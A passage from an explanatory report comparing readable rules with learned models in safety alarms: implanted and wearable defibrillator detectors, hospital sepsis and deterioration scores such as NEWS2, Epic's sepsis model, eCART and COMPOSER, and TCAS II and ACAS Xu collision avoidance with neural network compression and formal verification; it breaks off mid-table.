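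Another gap is that the contest's eight labels are all heart rhythms, with none for faulty leads or misread signals, such as a broken lead or electrical interference. In UNTOUCHED, the most common cause of inappropriate therapy was the device counting the heart's electrical recovery as an extra beat, which can make a heart beating 100 times per minute appear to beat 200 times. A doctor can spot the double count in a marked recording. A CNN might learn to ignore the extra signal, or it might respond to a damaged lead in a way nobody has seen, and we cannot tell which from the contest.

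It is also unclear how a doctor would correct a network after a wrong shock. Raising the cutoff on its score would reduce false alarms but could make the network miss dangerous rhythms unrelated to the error. Changing the beat-shape limit involves a similar tradeoff, but the doctor can check the limit against the match scores of the patient's own episodes. Retraining the network on one patient's few episodes would change thousands of weights, and someone would have to test it again before it could be relied on.

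Newell and colleagues tested a smaller learned model that might be easier to adjust. They reduced each recording to two scores, one for the timing of the beats and one for the complexity of the signal, and fitted a curve to separate appropriate from inappropriate therapies. A doctor could plot a new episode's scores and see which side of the curve they fall on. Newell and colleagues suggest refitting the curve to each patient's data once or twice a year. The best version misclassified 2 of 54 episodes, and both errors would have withheld treatment from a patient who needed it. They measured this on the same episodes they had used to fit the curve.

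### Learned detectors on the market

No implanted defibrillator on the market in 2026 appears to let a neural network decide when to shock. Neural networks do check recordings from implanted heart monitors, which cannot give shocks. Abbott's *Powering Hearts* describes networks that run on remote servers and filter out false detections before they reach a doctor. Implicity (2026) announced in July that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its software for similar work on monitors from all the major manufacturers. In these cascades the larger model runs outside the body, where battery life doesn't matter, and its errors do not set off a shock.

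One defibrillator on the US market uses a learned model to decide whether to shock, but patients wear it on the skin. The FDA approved the Jewel, an adhesive patch device, in April 2025 for people who cannot have an implant or refuse one. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) identifies its detector as a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Patients replace the battery and patches at least every eight days, so its power limit is far looser than an implant's.

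The Jewel combines a learned model with readable rules. The forest labels each stretch of several seconds as shockable or not, and an alarm starts only after a set number of shockable stretches in a row. *First human safety and effectiveness study of defibrillation* (Chovanec, Petrů and colleagues, 2024) gives the monitoring time before the alarm as 24 seconds. Once the alarm starts, a conscious patient can press a button to stop the shock, which the implanted devices described above do not allow.

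According to the FDA's summary, the forest detected 99.5% of 203 recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation and all 53 of rapid ventricular tachycardia, with one recording per person. It raised no false alarms on 135 recordings of normal rhythm or on 51 of atrial fibrillation, supraventricular tachycardia and other non-shockable rhythms. Those 51 recordings include the rhythms most likely to cause an inappropriate shock, but with so few recordings, the true false-alarm rate for this group could still be as high as 5%.

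## Hospital alarms for sepsis and sudden decline

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, according to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024). In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals use alarms to find patients who are deteriorating or have sepsis in time to give them antibiotics or move them to intensive care.

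The evidence for learned models is stronger in hospital alarms than in drowsiness warnings or implanted defibrillators. In one large comparison, the best learned model caught about as many deteriorating patients as a points score while alerting on a third fewer people. That model is a tree ensemble, though, and few hospital alarms use sequence models.

### How NEWS2 works

Britain's Royal College of Physicians released the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 so that hospitals would record and score vital signs in the same way. Its *Executive summary* (2017) presents the current version, NEWS2, which nurses can add up on paper. The college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), assigns these points:

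| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
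| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully responsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A separate oxygen scale covers patients whose lungs cannot clear enough carbon dioxide. For them, a saturation of 88% to 92% scores 0, and a high saturation on extra oxygen adds points because too much oxygen can harm them.

According to the college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total score of 5 or 6 should prompt an urgent response by clinicians trained to assess acute illness. At 7 or more, the response team must include staff with critical-care skills. A score of 3 on any single measurement should prompt an urgent review on the ward, even if the total is low. *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires nurses to repeat the measurements within 12 hours if the total is 0, within 4 to 6 hours if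 it is 1 to 4, and within 1 hour if it is 5 or more or any single measurement scores 3.

### One patient scored by hand

Suppose a woman is recovering from bowel surgery. A nurse measures her vital signs three times in one day, and each time the patient is alert and breathing without extra oxygen.

| Measurement | 8 a.m. | 2 p.m. | 8 p.m. | Points at 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
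| Oxygen saturation | 98% | 96% | 95% | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 142 | 112 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 76 | 90 | 104 | 1 |
| Temperature | 37.1 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 1 |
| **Total score** | **0** | **0** | **6** | |

The 8 p.m. total of 6 calls for an urgent response. The chart shows that her breathing rate contributed two points and four other measurements contributed one each. If she had been breathing 20 times a minute, the total would have been 4, below the limit of 5. If any one of the other four measurements had been normal instead, the total would have been 5, and the alert would have remained.

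The 2 p.m. column shows the main weakness of NEWS2, which is that it uses only the latest readings. Every measurement had moved toward danger since the morning, and her blood pressure had fallen by 30. But each was still just inside the normal range, so the total was 0 and the rules allowed the nurse to wait 12 hours before measuring again. A nurse can see the decline by comparing the columns.

The same design causes false alarms in patients with stable, long-term conditions. Someone whose pulse is always 115 because of atrial fibrillation gets two points at every check. NEWS2 also leaves out age, frailty and blood tests, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out.

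### Which learned alarms are sequence models

Hospitals and researchers have tried several learned alternatives, but only the last one in this table carries information from one moment to the next.

| System | Predicts | Calculation | Sequence model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | Sepsis | Logistic regression | No |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | Sepsis | Tree ensemble | No |
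| eCARTv5 | Death or transfer to intensive care | Tree ensemble | No |
| COMPOSER | Sepsis within 4 hours | Feed-forward neural network | No |
| DeepMind's kidney model | Acute kidney injury within 48 hours | Recurrent neural network | Yes |

A feed-forward network passes its inputs through its layers once and retains nothing for the next prediction, so it can respond to a trend only if its inputs include that trend. The same is true of a regression or a tree ensemble, and eCART depends heavily on trend inputs.

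### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems, whose patient record software covered 48% of US acute-care hospital beds in 2022, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, simple enough to print on a page, but Epic kept it proprietary, which makes it a black box by Rudin's definition.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of the model by University of Michigan researchers on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model updated its score every 15 minutes. It alerted on 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients for each true case. In only 183 of the 843 cases, the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have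 had to check 38 patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have improved.

The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted.

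The first version also used antibiotics as an input, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A score could therefore rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, which improves a model's test results without helping patients or staff. Publishing the inputs and weights would probably have exposed this problem before hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

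Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Epic had replaced the regression with a tree ensemble, and each health system tuned it on its own past patients. With the alarm threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, so staff would check 4 to 8 patients for each true case, compared with 7 to 14 for the first version at the same sensitivity. The larger model is clearly better, but the local tuning and corrected training data may account for part of the gain.

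Its performance also varied widely between hospitals. The median warning time before patients met the criteria for sepsis ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours. Catching 60% of cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so one hospital could not safely copy another's.

The number of alerts per true case depends on how the hospital counts them. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient's score can stay above the alert limit for hours. Wong and colleagues found between 24 and 69 alerts per true case when they counted each high score as an alert and only sepsis in the next four hours as a success. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make the alerts more accurate.

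### Six warning scores on the same patients

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the northeastern United States. In 16,693 of these stays (4.6%), the patient died on the ward or moved from the ward to intensive care. To make the comparison fair, they chose thresholds that roughly matched either the sensitivity of the original NEWS at 5 or its false-alarm rate at 7. They matched the scores on individual readings, so the sensitivities for whole stays differ somewhat.

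| Score and limit | Stays with an alert | Sensitivity | Alerted patients per true case | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 5.3 | 22 |
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 8.2 | 31 |
| NEWS2, 6 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 7.8 | 28 |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 8.9 | 31 |
| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 3.7 | 11 |
| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 4.6 | 8 |
| NEWS2, 8 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 4.6 | 6 |
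| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 4.2 | 1 |

At the lower limits, eCART alerted on 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. At the higher limits, it caught 1,473 more deteriorations with 4,809 fewer alerts.

NEWS gave a median warning nine hours longer than eCART at the lower limit, but this does not clearly make it better. A score that alerted on every patient at admission would give the longest warning. Part of the difference may come from NEWS alerting more readily, sometimes long before anything was wrong.

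The label "AI" did not reliably indicate better performance. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary model separate from the sepsis model, and the Rothman Index, another commercial score, both did worse than NEWS at both limits. The Rothman Index caught 47.5% of deteriorations at its higher limit.

Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead to its tree ensemble, which handles interactions and missing values, and to dozens of extra inputs, particularly trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, both of which a nurse could read off a chart. A points score that included them might reduce eCART's lead, but the study did not test one, so its results don't show how much of the lead comes from better inputs and how much from a larger model.

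The size of eCART's lead is uncertain. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, which makes eCART. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from records, whereas clinicians could see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time and may have acted on them. In two earlier studies at other hospitals, the Epic index appeared to outperform NEWS. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), only 9.0% of eCART's high readings at a threshold of 93 preceded a deterioration, compared with 17.3% at a threshold of 94 in the head-to-head study. Its sensitivity was about 52% in both. eCART still beat NEWS in the 2025 study, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.766.

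### What a recurrent network gains from a patient's history

Kidney injury shows why a patient's history can matter. Doctors diagnose it largely from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, for example to 1.5 times the patient's usual level within a week. A reading of 1.2 milligrams per deciliter is unremarkable in someone who always has about 1.2 but indicates kidney injury in someone whose usual level is 0.8, so a limit on the latest reading alone cannot separate the two patients.

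An engineer could solve this problem by dividing each reading by the patient's usual level. A recurrent network can learn to keep the usual level in its state, along with other events nobody thought to turn into a feature. It might learn, for example, that a small rise in creatinine means more if it follows a certain drug and a drop in blood pressure two days earlier, but the stored values have no labels, as with the fan's LSTM.

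DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this approach with the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 703,782 adults. The network predicted 55.8% of kidney injuries in hospital patients, and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for every true one. *Emerging early diagnostic methods for acute kidney injury* adds that the network had three recurrent layers of 200 units and alerted on fewer than 3% of inpatients a day.

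Two false alerts per true one is a good ratio for a hospital alarm, but it comes from tests on past records. The patients were also 93.6% male, and models trained on their data did worse for women, according to *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* (2026).

Later comparisons give conflicting results on how much the recurrent design itself contributes. *Machine learning for acute kidney injury* describes a 2021 recurrent model that beat the tree ensemble XGBoost on data from its own hospital and on outside data. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) found that boosted trees did better than an LSTM for intensive care patients in every sex, age and diagnosis group it examined.

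*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) reports the best result for sequence models. It uses data from 157,323 admissions to compare three neural networks (an LSTM with attention, a CNN and a Transformer) against XGBoost and logistic regression. On data from other hospitals, the networks had AUROCs of about 0.96, while the two simpler models had 0.63 to 0.69. A gap this large is unusual, and the simpler models may have failed on the new hospitals' data for reasons that would not apply elsewhere.

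The study also simulated live monitoring, with a new prediction every 12 hours before the injury. The CNN had the highest AUROC on single predictions, 0.961, but also the worst alert burden, since staff would have had to evaluate between 18 and 564 patients to find one true case. The Transformer had a lower AUROC, 0.924, but staff would have had to evaluate only 1.5 to 2.4 patients per true case.

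### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

An alarm that is accurate on past records may still not help patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened after two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis. COMPOSER reads vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other records once an hour. If the predicted risk is high, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert and the inputs that contributed most to the prediction.

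*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER can also label a case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. It does this when the data look too different from the training examples, whether because of an entry error, missing values or an unfamiliar kind of patient. COMPOSER's developers had earlier reported that this cut false alarms by 75%. With the threshold set for 80% sensitivity, 20.1% of alerts were correct in earlier tests.

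The before-and-after study covered 5,065 sepsis patients in the 705 days before the alarm's launch and 1,152 in the 145 days after it. Of the patients treated after the launch, 9.5% died in the hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for age, illness, season and other factors predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alarm. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 fewer deaths. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments was also five percentage points higher than predicted.

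This is encouraging, but more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Actual mortality fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The 95% interval for the benefit ran from 0.3 to 3.5 points. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other, and the study had no comparison emergency department without the alarm.

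The number of alerts gives another reason to doubt the estimate that COMPOSER saved 22 lives. It produced 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 over the whole period. If one in five was correct, as in the earlier tests, the alerts reached about 225 patients with sepsis. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of them would have died, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to save 22 lives. Either the alerts were more accurate in live use, or the launch made staff more watchful for sepsis in general, or the estimate is too high. Boussina and colleagues call for a randomized trial, which could help settle this.

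There is little randomized evidence on sepsis models. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial with 142 patients in which a machine-learning alarm reduced deaths and shortened stays. They also cite a small randomized project at a single center in which patients did better with Epic's sepsis score, the same product that performed poorly at Michigan. An inaccurate alarm may still help if staff respond well to it.

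Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch uses a recurrent network at the bedside, whereas COMPOSER has no recurrent part. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) describes Sepsis Watch's six-month pilot, in which the system updated risk scores hourly and found about seven high-risk patients a day. Boussina and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Duke had not yet reported any effect on patient outcomes. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), which also includes COMPOSER, researchers used a Transformer called Shock-Net to sort patients by their risk of shock for analysis.

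### Why attention is scarcer than computing

These alarms give warning hours ahead, so a few seconds of computing make no difference. They also require little computation. If the three layers of DeepMind's network were LSTMs, each update would take about 1.4 million multiplications. Scoring 1,000 patients once an hour would then take an average of 400,000 multiplications a second, less than a quarter of what the fan's LSTM requires.

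The long delays come from people, laboratories and hospital computer systems. A NEWS2 total can't change until a nurse checks the patient again. Epic's second model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site for this reason. Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during its pilot, which means about 29 hours of downtime in six months.

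Hospitals cannot easily add staff attention. Nurses and doctors who receive many false alarms start to ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. Sepsis is uncommon enough that even an accurate alarm will often be wrong, by the same arithmetic as in the fan example. False alarms can also draw nurses and intensive-care beds away from patients who need them more. COMPOSER placed a light burden on staff, with 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. If a fifth of those were correct, each nurse would see a true alert about every three months.

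Knowing the reason for an alert helps a nurse decide what to do next. In the example above, the nurse can see that the breathing rate contributed the most points and count the patient's breaths again. If the true rate is 18, the total drops to 4 and the urgent alert no longer applies. COMPOSER's list of top inputs also shows the nurse what to check, and it may include a blood result that NEWS2 does not use. But the list does not show how far a value would have to change to cancel the alert, and such rankings can be unreliable.

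Nurses in San Diego left only 5.9% of alerts unacknowledged and answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. The study had no group that received alerts without reasons, so it cannot show whether the reasons made nurses more willing to respond. A high response rate can also reflect too much trust. Edelson and colleagues cite a randomized study with written patient cases in which clinicians tended to follow an AI's advice even when the AI was biased.

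### What the FDA asks of decision-support software

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued in January, recommends that developers provide:

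- the intended users and patients, and the inputs the software needs;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

The guidance applies these recommendations to software of any complexity, including proprietary products. It says that seeing how the logic applied to a particular patient helps a clinician understand the basis for a recommendation. But it does not require a calculation that a person can follow from start to finish, so a well-documented neural network could meet this condition.

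In a March 2026 briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device, along with software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. The FDA treats sepsis alarms this way because it considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have time for an independent review. It is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which it expects to increase under time pressure.

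An urgent alarm is therefore not exempt from regulation as a medical device just because its calculation is readable. Software that added up a NEWS2 score and paged an emergency team would probably count as a device too, even though any nurse could check the total. Software that uses trends also falls outside the exemption, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a "pattern" and the exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes patterns. Routine vital signs from a single check generally do not count as a pattern.

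Many hospitals have adopted alarms without formal vetting. When Edelson and colleagues published their comparison in October 2024, the FDA had cleared only two general early warning scores, eCARTv5 and the Rothman Index. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available early warning score, had not been formally vetted.

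## Airborne collision avoidance and the certification of aircraft software

A collision warning in an airliner leaves the pilots less than a minute to act, whereas a sepsis alarm can come hours ahead. The warning comes from TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which uses threshold rules. The United States requires it on airliners with more than 30 seats. For a similar system on drones, engineers have implemented the same decision logic as a table, a group of neural networks and a decision diagram, so the resources each version needs can be compared directly.

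### Seconds to closest approach

TCAS II measures danger in time instead of distance. A booklet by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that it divides the distance to another aircraft by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. With the distance r in nautical miles and the closing speed v in knots, the time in seconds is

τ = 3,600 × r / v

A vertical version divides the difference in altitude by the rate at which it is shrinking. Both the distance and the altitude must be within their limits before TCAS II alerts the pilots. A traffic advisory tells them to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The time limits grow with altitude:

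| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds) | Resolution advisory (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 20 | None |
| 1,000–2,350 | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 | 35 |

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 8,000 feet and 250 knots, and another aircraft approaches head-on at 8,300 feet and 230 knots. They close at 480 knots, or one nautical mile every 7.5 seconds.

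1. At about 5.3 nautical miles, τ falls to 40 seconds. The altitude difference of 300 feet is within the fixed limit of 850, so the pilots get a traffic advisory.
2. Fifteen seconds later, at about 3.3 nautical miles, τ falls to 25 seconds. The altitude limit is now 600 feet, so a resolution advisory follows.
3. TCAS II compares a climb with a descent. It assumes that the pilots react within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the airliner about 460 feet before the closest approach. A descent would leave 760 feet between the aircraft. A climb would take the airliner through the other's altitude and leave only 160.
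4. The system looks for the mildest instruction that leaves at least 350 feet. Staying level would leave 300, so it tells the pilots to descend.

An investigator can rework this decision by hand for other altitudes. If the other aircraft had been at 8,400 feet, an instruction not to climb would have been enough. If it had been at 8,700 feet, the pilots would have received only the traffic advisory.

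The time rule fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 30 knots, τ would not reach 25 seconds until the aircraft were 0.21 nautical miles apart. TCAS II therefore adds a minimum distance, which is 0.55 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at this altitude.

### Why nuisance alerts led to ACAS X

Manufacturers tested collision warning systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s. These worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that the systems would raise so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that pilots would lose trust in them.

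TCAS II has had the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and its pilots plan to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is 1,250 feet below, the vertical time is 25 seconds, and a resolution advisory can sound just before the pilots level off.

The 1993 version of the software was meant mainly to reduce nuisance alerts at low altitude and in maneuvers like this one. The 1997 version added a filter for aircraft that would pass well to the side. It also reduced the number of advisories that told climbing pilots to descend or descending pilots to climb, because pilots did not follow most of them. Each change was readable, but the FAA describes the result as having "numerous special conditions spread throughout the functions". Still, safety studies found that TCAS II cuts near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it also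 causes a few.

ACAS X, the intended successor, replaces hand-written rules with a table computed by optimization. Its purpose is to reduce collisions further while keeping unnecessary alerts to a minimum, according to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. Designers assign a cost to a collision, to an alert and to other unwanted events, and supply a model of how aircraft move. A computer then works backward from possible collisions to find the expected cost of each advisory a in each situation s:

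cost(s, a) = immediate cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost available in s′

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and chooses the advisory with the lowest cost.

For example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 100 for an alert. If the chance of a collision is 2% without a turn and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 200 for staying silent and 110 for alerting, so the system alerts. If the chance without a turn is only 0.5%, the expected penalty for staying silent is 50, which is less than the penalty for an alert, so the system stays silent. Designers can reduce nuisance alerts by raising the penalty for an alert instead of writing another special condition.

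The table makes attribution harder, however. An investigator can find the entry behind an advisory and compare the costs it assigns to the alternatives. But those costs depend on the model of aircraft motion and on millions of linked situations, and nobody can rework that calculation by hand.

### Fitting the drone table into a small computer

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can advise a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or indicate that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its table uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

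In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) worked with a table that held one number for each of five advisories in each of 120 million situations. These 600 million numbers took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after designers had shrunk the original table by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers needed a version smaller than about 120 megabytes.

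A single neural network trained to imitate the table took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size, but ran 50 times slower. Julian and colleagues then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of vertical time and previous advisory. Together they needed about the same memory as the single network, but ran 3% faster than the table because only one runs at a time.

The network was clearly the more efficient choice, and it also matched the table more closely than the decision trees that Julian and colleagues tried. Advisories from trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table's in more than 6% of situations, compared with 2% for the large network. A 100-megabyte tree would also be too large for a person to read.

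In 10 million simulated encounters, the final group of networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.47, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The networks alerted slightly less often but reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

All of these are feed-forward networks, not sequence models. They receive the previous advisory as an input but keep no other information from one second to the next.

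A more recent method challenges the networks' advantage. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) converted the five tables, one for each previous advisory, into charts of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged.

| Form | Memory per table | Average time on a desktop computer | Agreement with the table when a turn is needed |
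|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 microseconds | 100% |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds | 57–70% |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 microseconds | 100% |

The networks are still the smallest, but the five diagrams together take up only about 12 megabytes, well within the limit for older aircraft computers.

The low agreement should be interpreted cautiously because Boniol and colleagues tested only five of the 45 networks. Their tables also contain about 449 million situations in total, compared with 120 million in the table Julian and colleagues described. The networks probably learned from an earlier version of the tables, so some disagreements may come from changes to the tables rather than errors by the networks.

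The diagrams also store only the best advisory, so they work only when there is one other aircraft. To handle several nearby aircraft, ACAS Xu combines the scores of all the advisories for each one, and the networks supply those scores. The diagrams are not readable in the way a TCAS rule is. Each decision follows a path of at most 30 questions about the situation, but a typical question is whether one binary digit in the code for the distance is 1.

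### What Reluplex proved

Julian and colleagues point out that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behavior in every situation. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a network has a given property for every input in a range. Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to do this for the 45 small networks.

Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which output max(0, x). A ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once every ReLU's state is known, the whole network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, leaving the ReLUs undecided for as long as possible and splitting the problem in two only when necessary. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violation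 exists.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that the worst cases probably become intractable as networks grow. Their results on ten properties show both the value of the method and its cost:

- On 42 networks, Reluplex proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead.
- For a property about distant, slower aircraft, it succeeded on 41 networks and ran out of time on four. The successful proofs took about 110 hours in total.
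- One network violated a rule about which advisory may follow a weak left turn. Reluplex produced an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain it.

These proofs cover a single decision at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) also modelled the aircraft's motion. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. Their search worked backward from near-collisions and usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

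Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covered drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covered a single fixed speed for each aircraft. They also found a likely cause for one failure. A few seconds before the near-collision, the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are far apart as network inputs, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

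Proofs also depend on someone choosing the right property. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables and found that several were false for some tables. Verification cannot show whether those properties fail to describe what the designers wanted or the tables contain mistakes.

### Why sequence models are harder to verify

Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that an algorithm can always decide, given enough time, whether a feed-forward network built from ReLUs has a property written in linear arithmetic. For recurrent networks, however, some basic questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them for every network. One is whether some input sequence, of any length, would make the network give a certain output.

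This result assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited sequences. A real LSTM has limited precision, and engineers can limit the proof to a fixed window by copying the network once for each time step to form one large feed-forward network. The fan's LSTM in the first section uses 320 curved functions per step (three gates and two tanh operations for each of 64 units), so a three-second window has 96,000. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which are easier to analyze because they consist of straight segments.

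A Transformer creates a different problem. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the attention calculation as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that produces the attention weights. In an ordinary layer, the program multiplies inputs by fixed weights. Here it multiplies queries by keys, and both change with the input. If a query value can lie between 1 and 2 and a key value between −1 and 3, their product can lie anywhere from −2 to 6. A verifier has to bound many such products, then the exponentials and division inside the softmax, and the bounds become looser with each layer. When they are too loose, the verifier can't prove a property even if it is true.

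Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and accepts recurrent networks and Transformers as well as simpler designs. One benchmark uses an image network with 138 million weights, although some of its tests change only a single pixel.

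The competition's Transformers are much smaller. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The models classify small images correctly only about 60% of the time, and the task is to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range does not change the classification. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Collins Aerospace submitted the benchmark most relevant to aircraft, which consists of three CNNs that estimate a component's remaining life from a window of sensor readings. These networks process time series without recurrent or attention layers, so verifying them avoids the hardest parts of the problem.

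### CNN, LSTM and Transformer on flight data

The extra difficulty might be worthwhile if sequence models performed much better on flight data. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LiteInception*, compared several networks on 11,446 flights by Cessna 172 training aircraft. The task was fault diagnosis after a flight, not collision warning. Flights before a repair counted as faulty and flights after it as normal. Each recording had 2,048 readings from each of 15 sensor channels, including engine temperatures, oil pressure and electrical current.

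The false-alarm rates in this table follow from the reported precision, sensitivity and share of faulty flights. The last two columns are for a second task, naming which of 19 faults an aircraft has.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False alarms on normal flights | Correct fault named | Time on an ordinary processor (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 78.6% | 81.8% | 24% | 74.8% | 1.8 |
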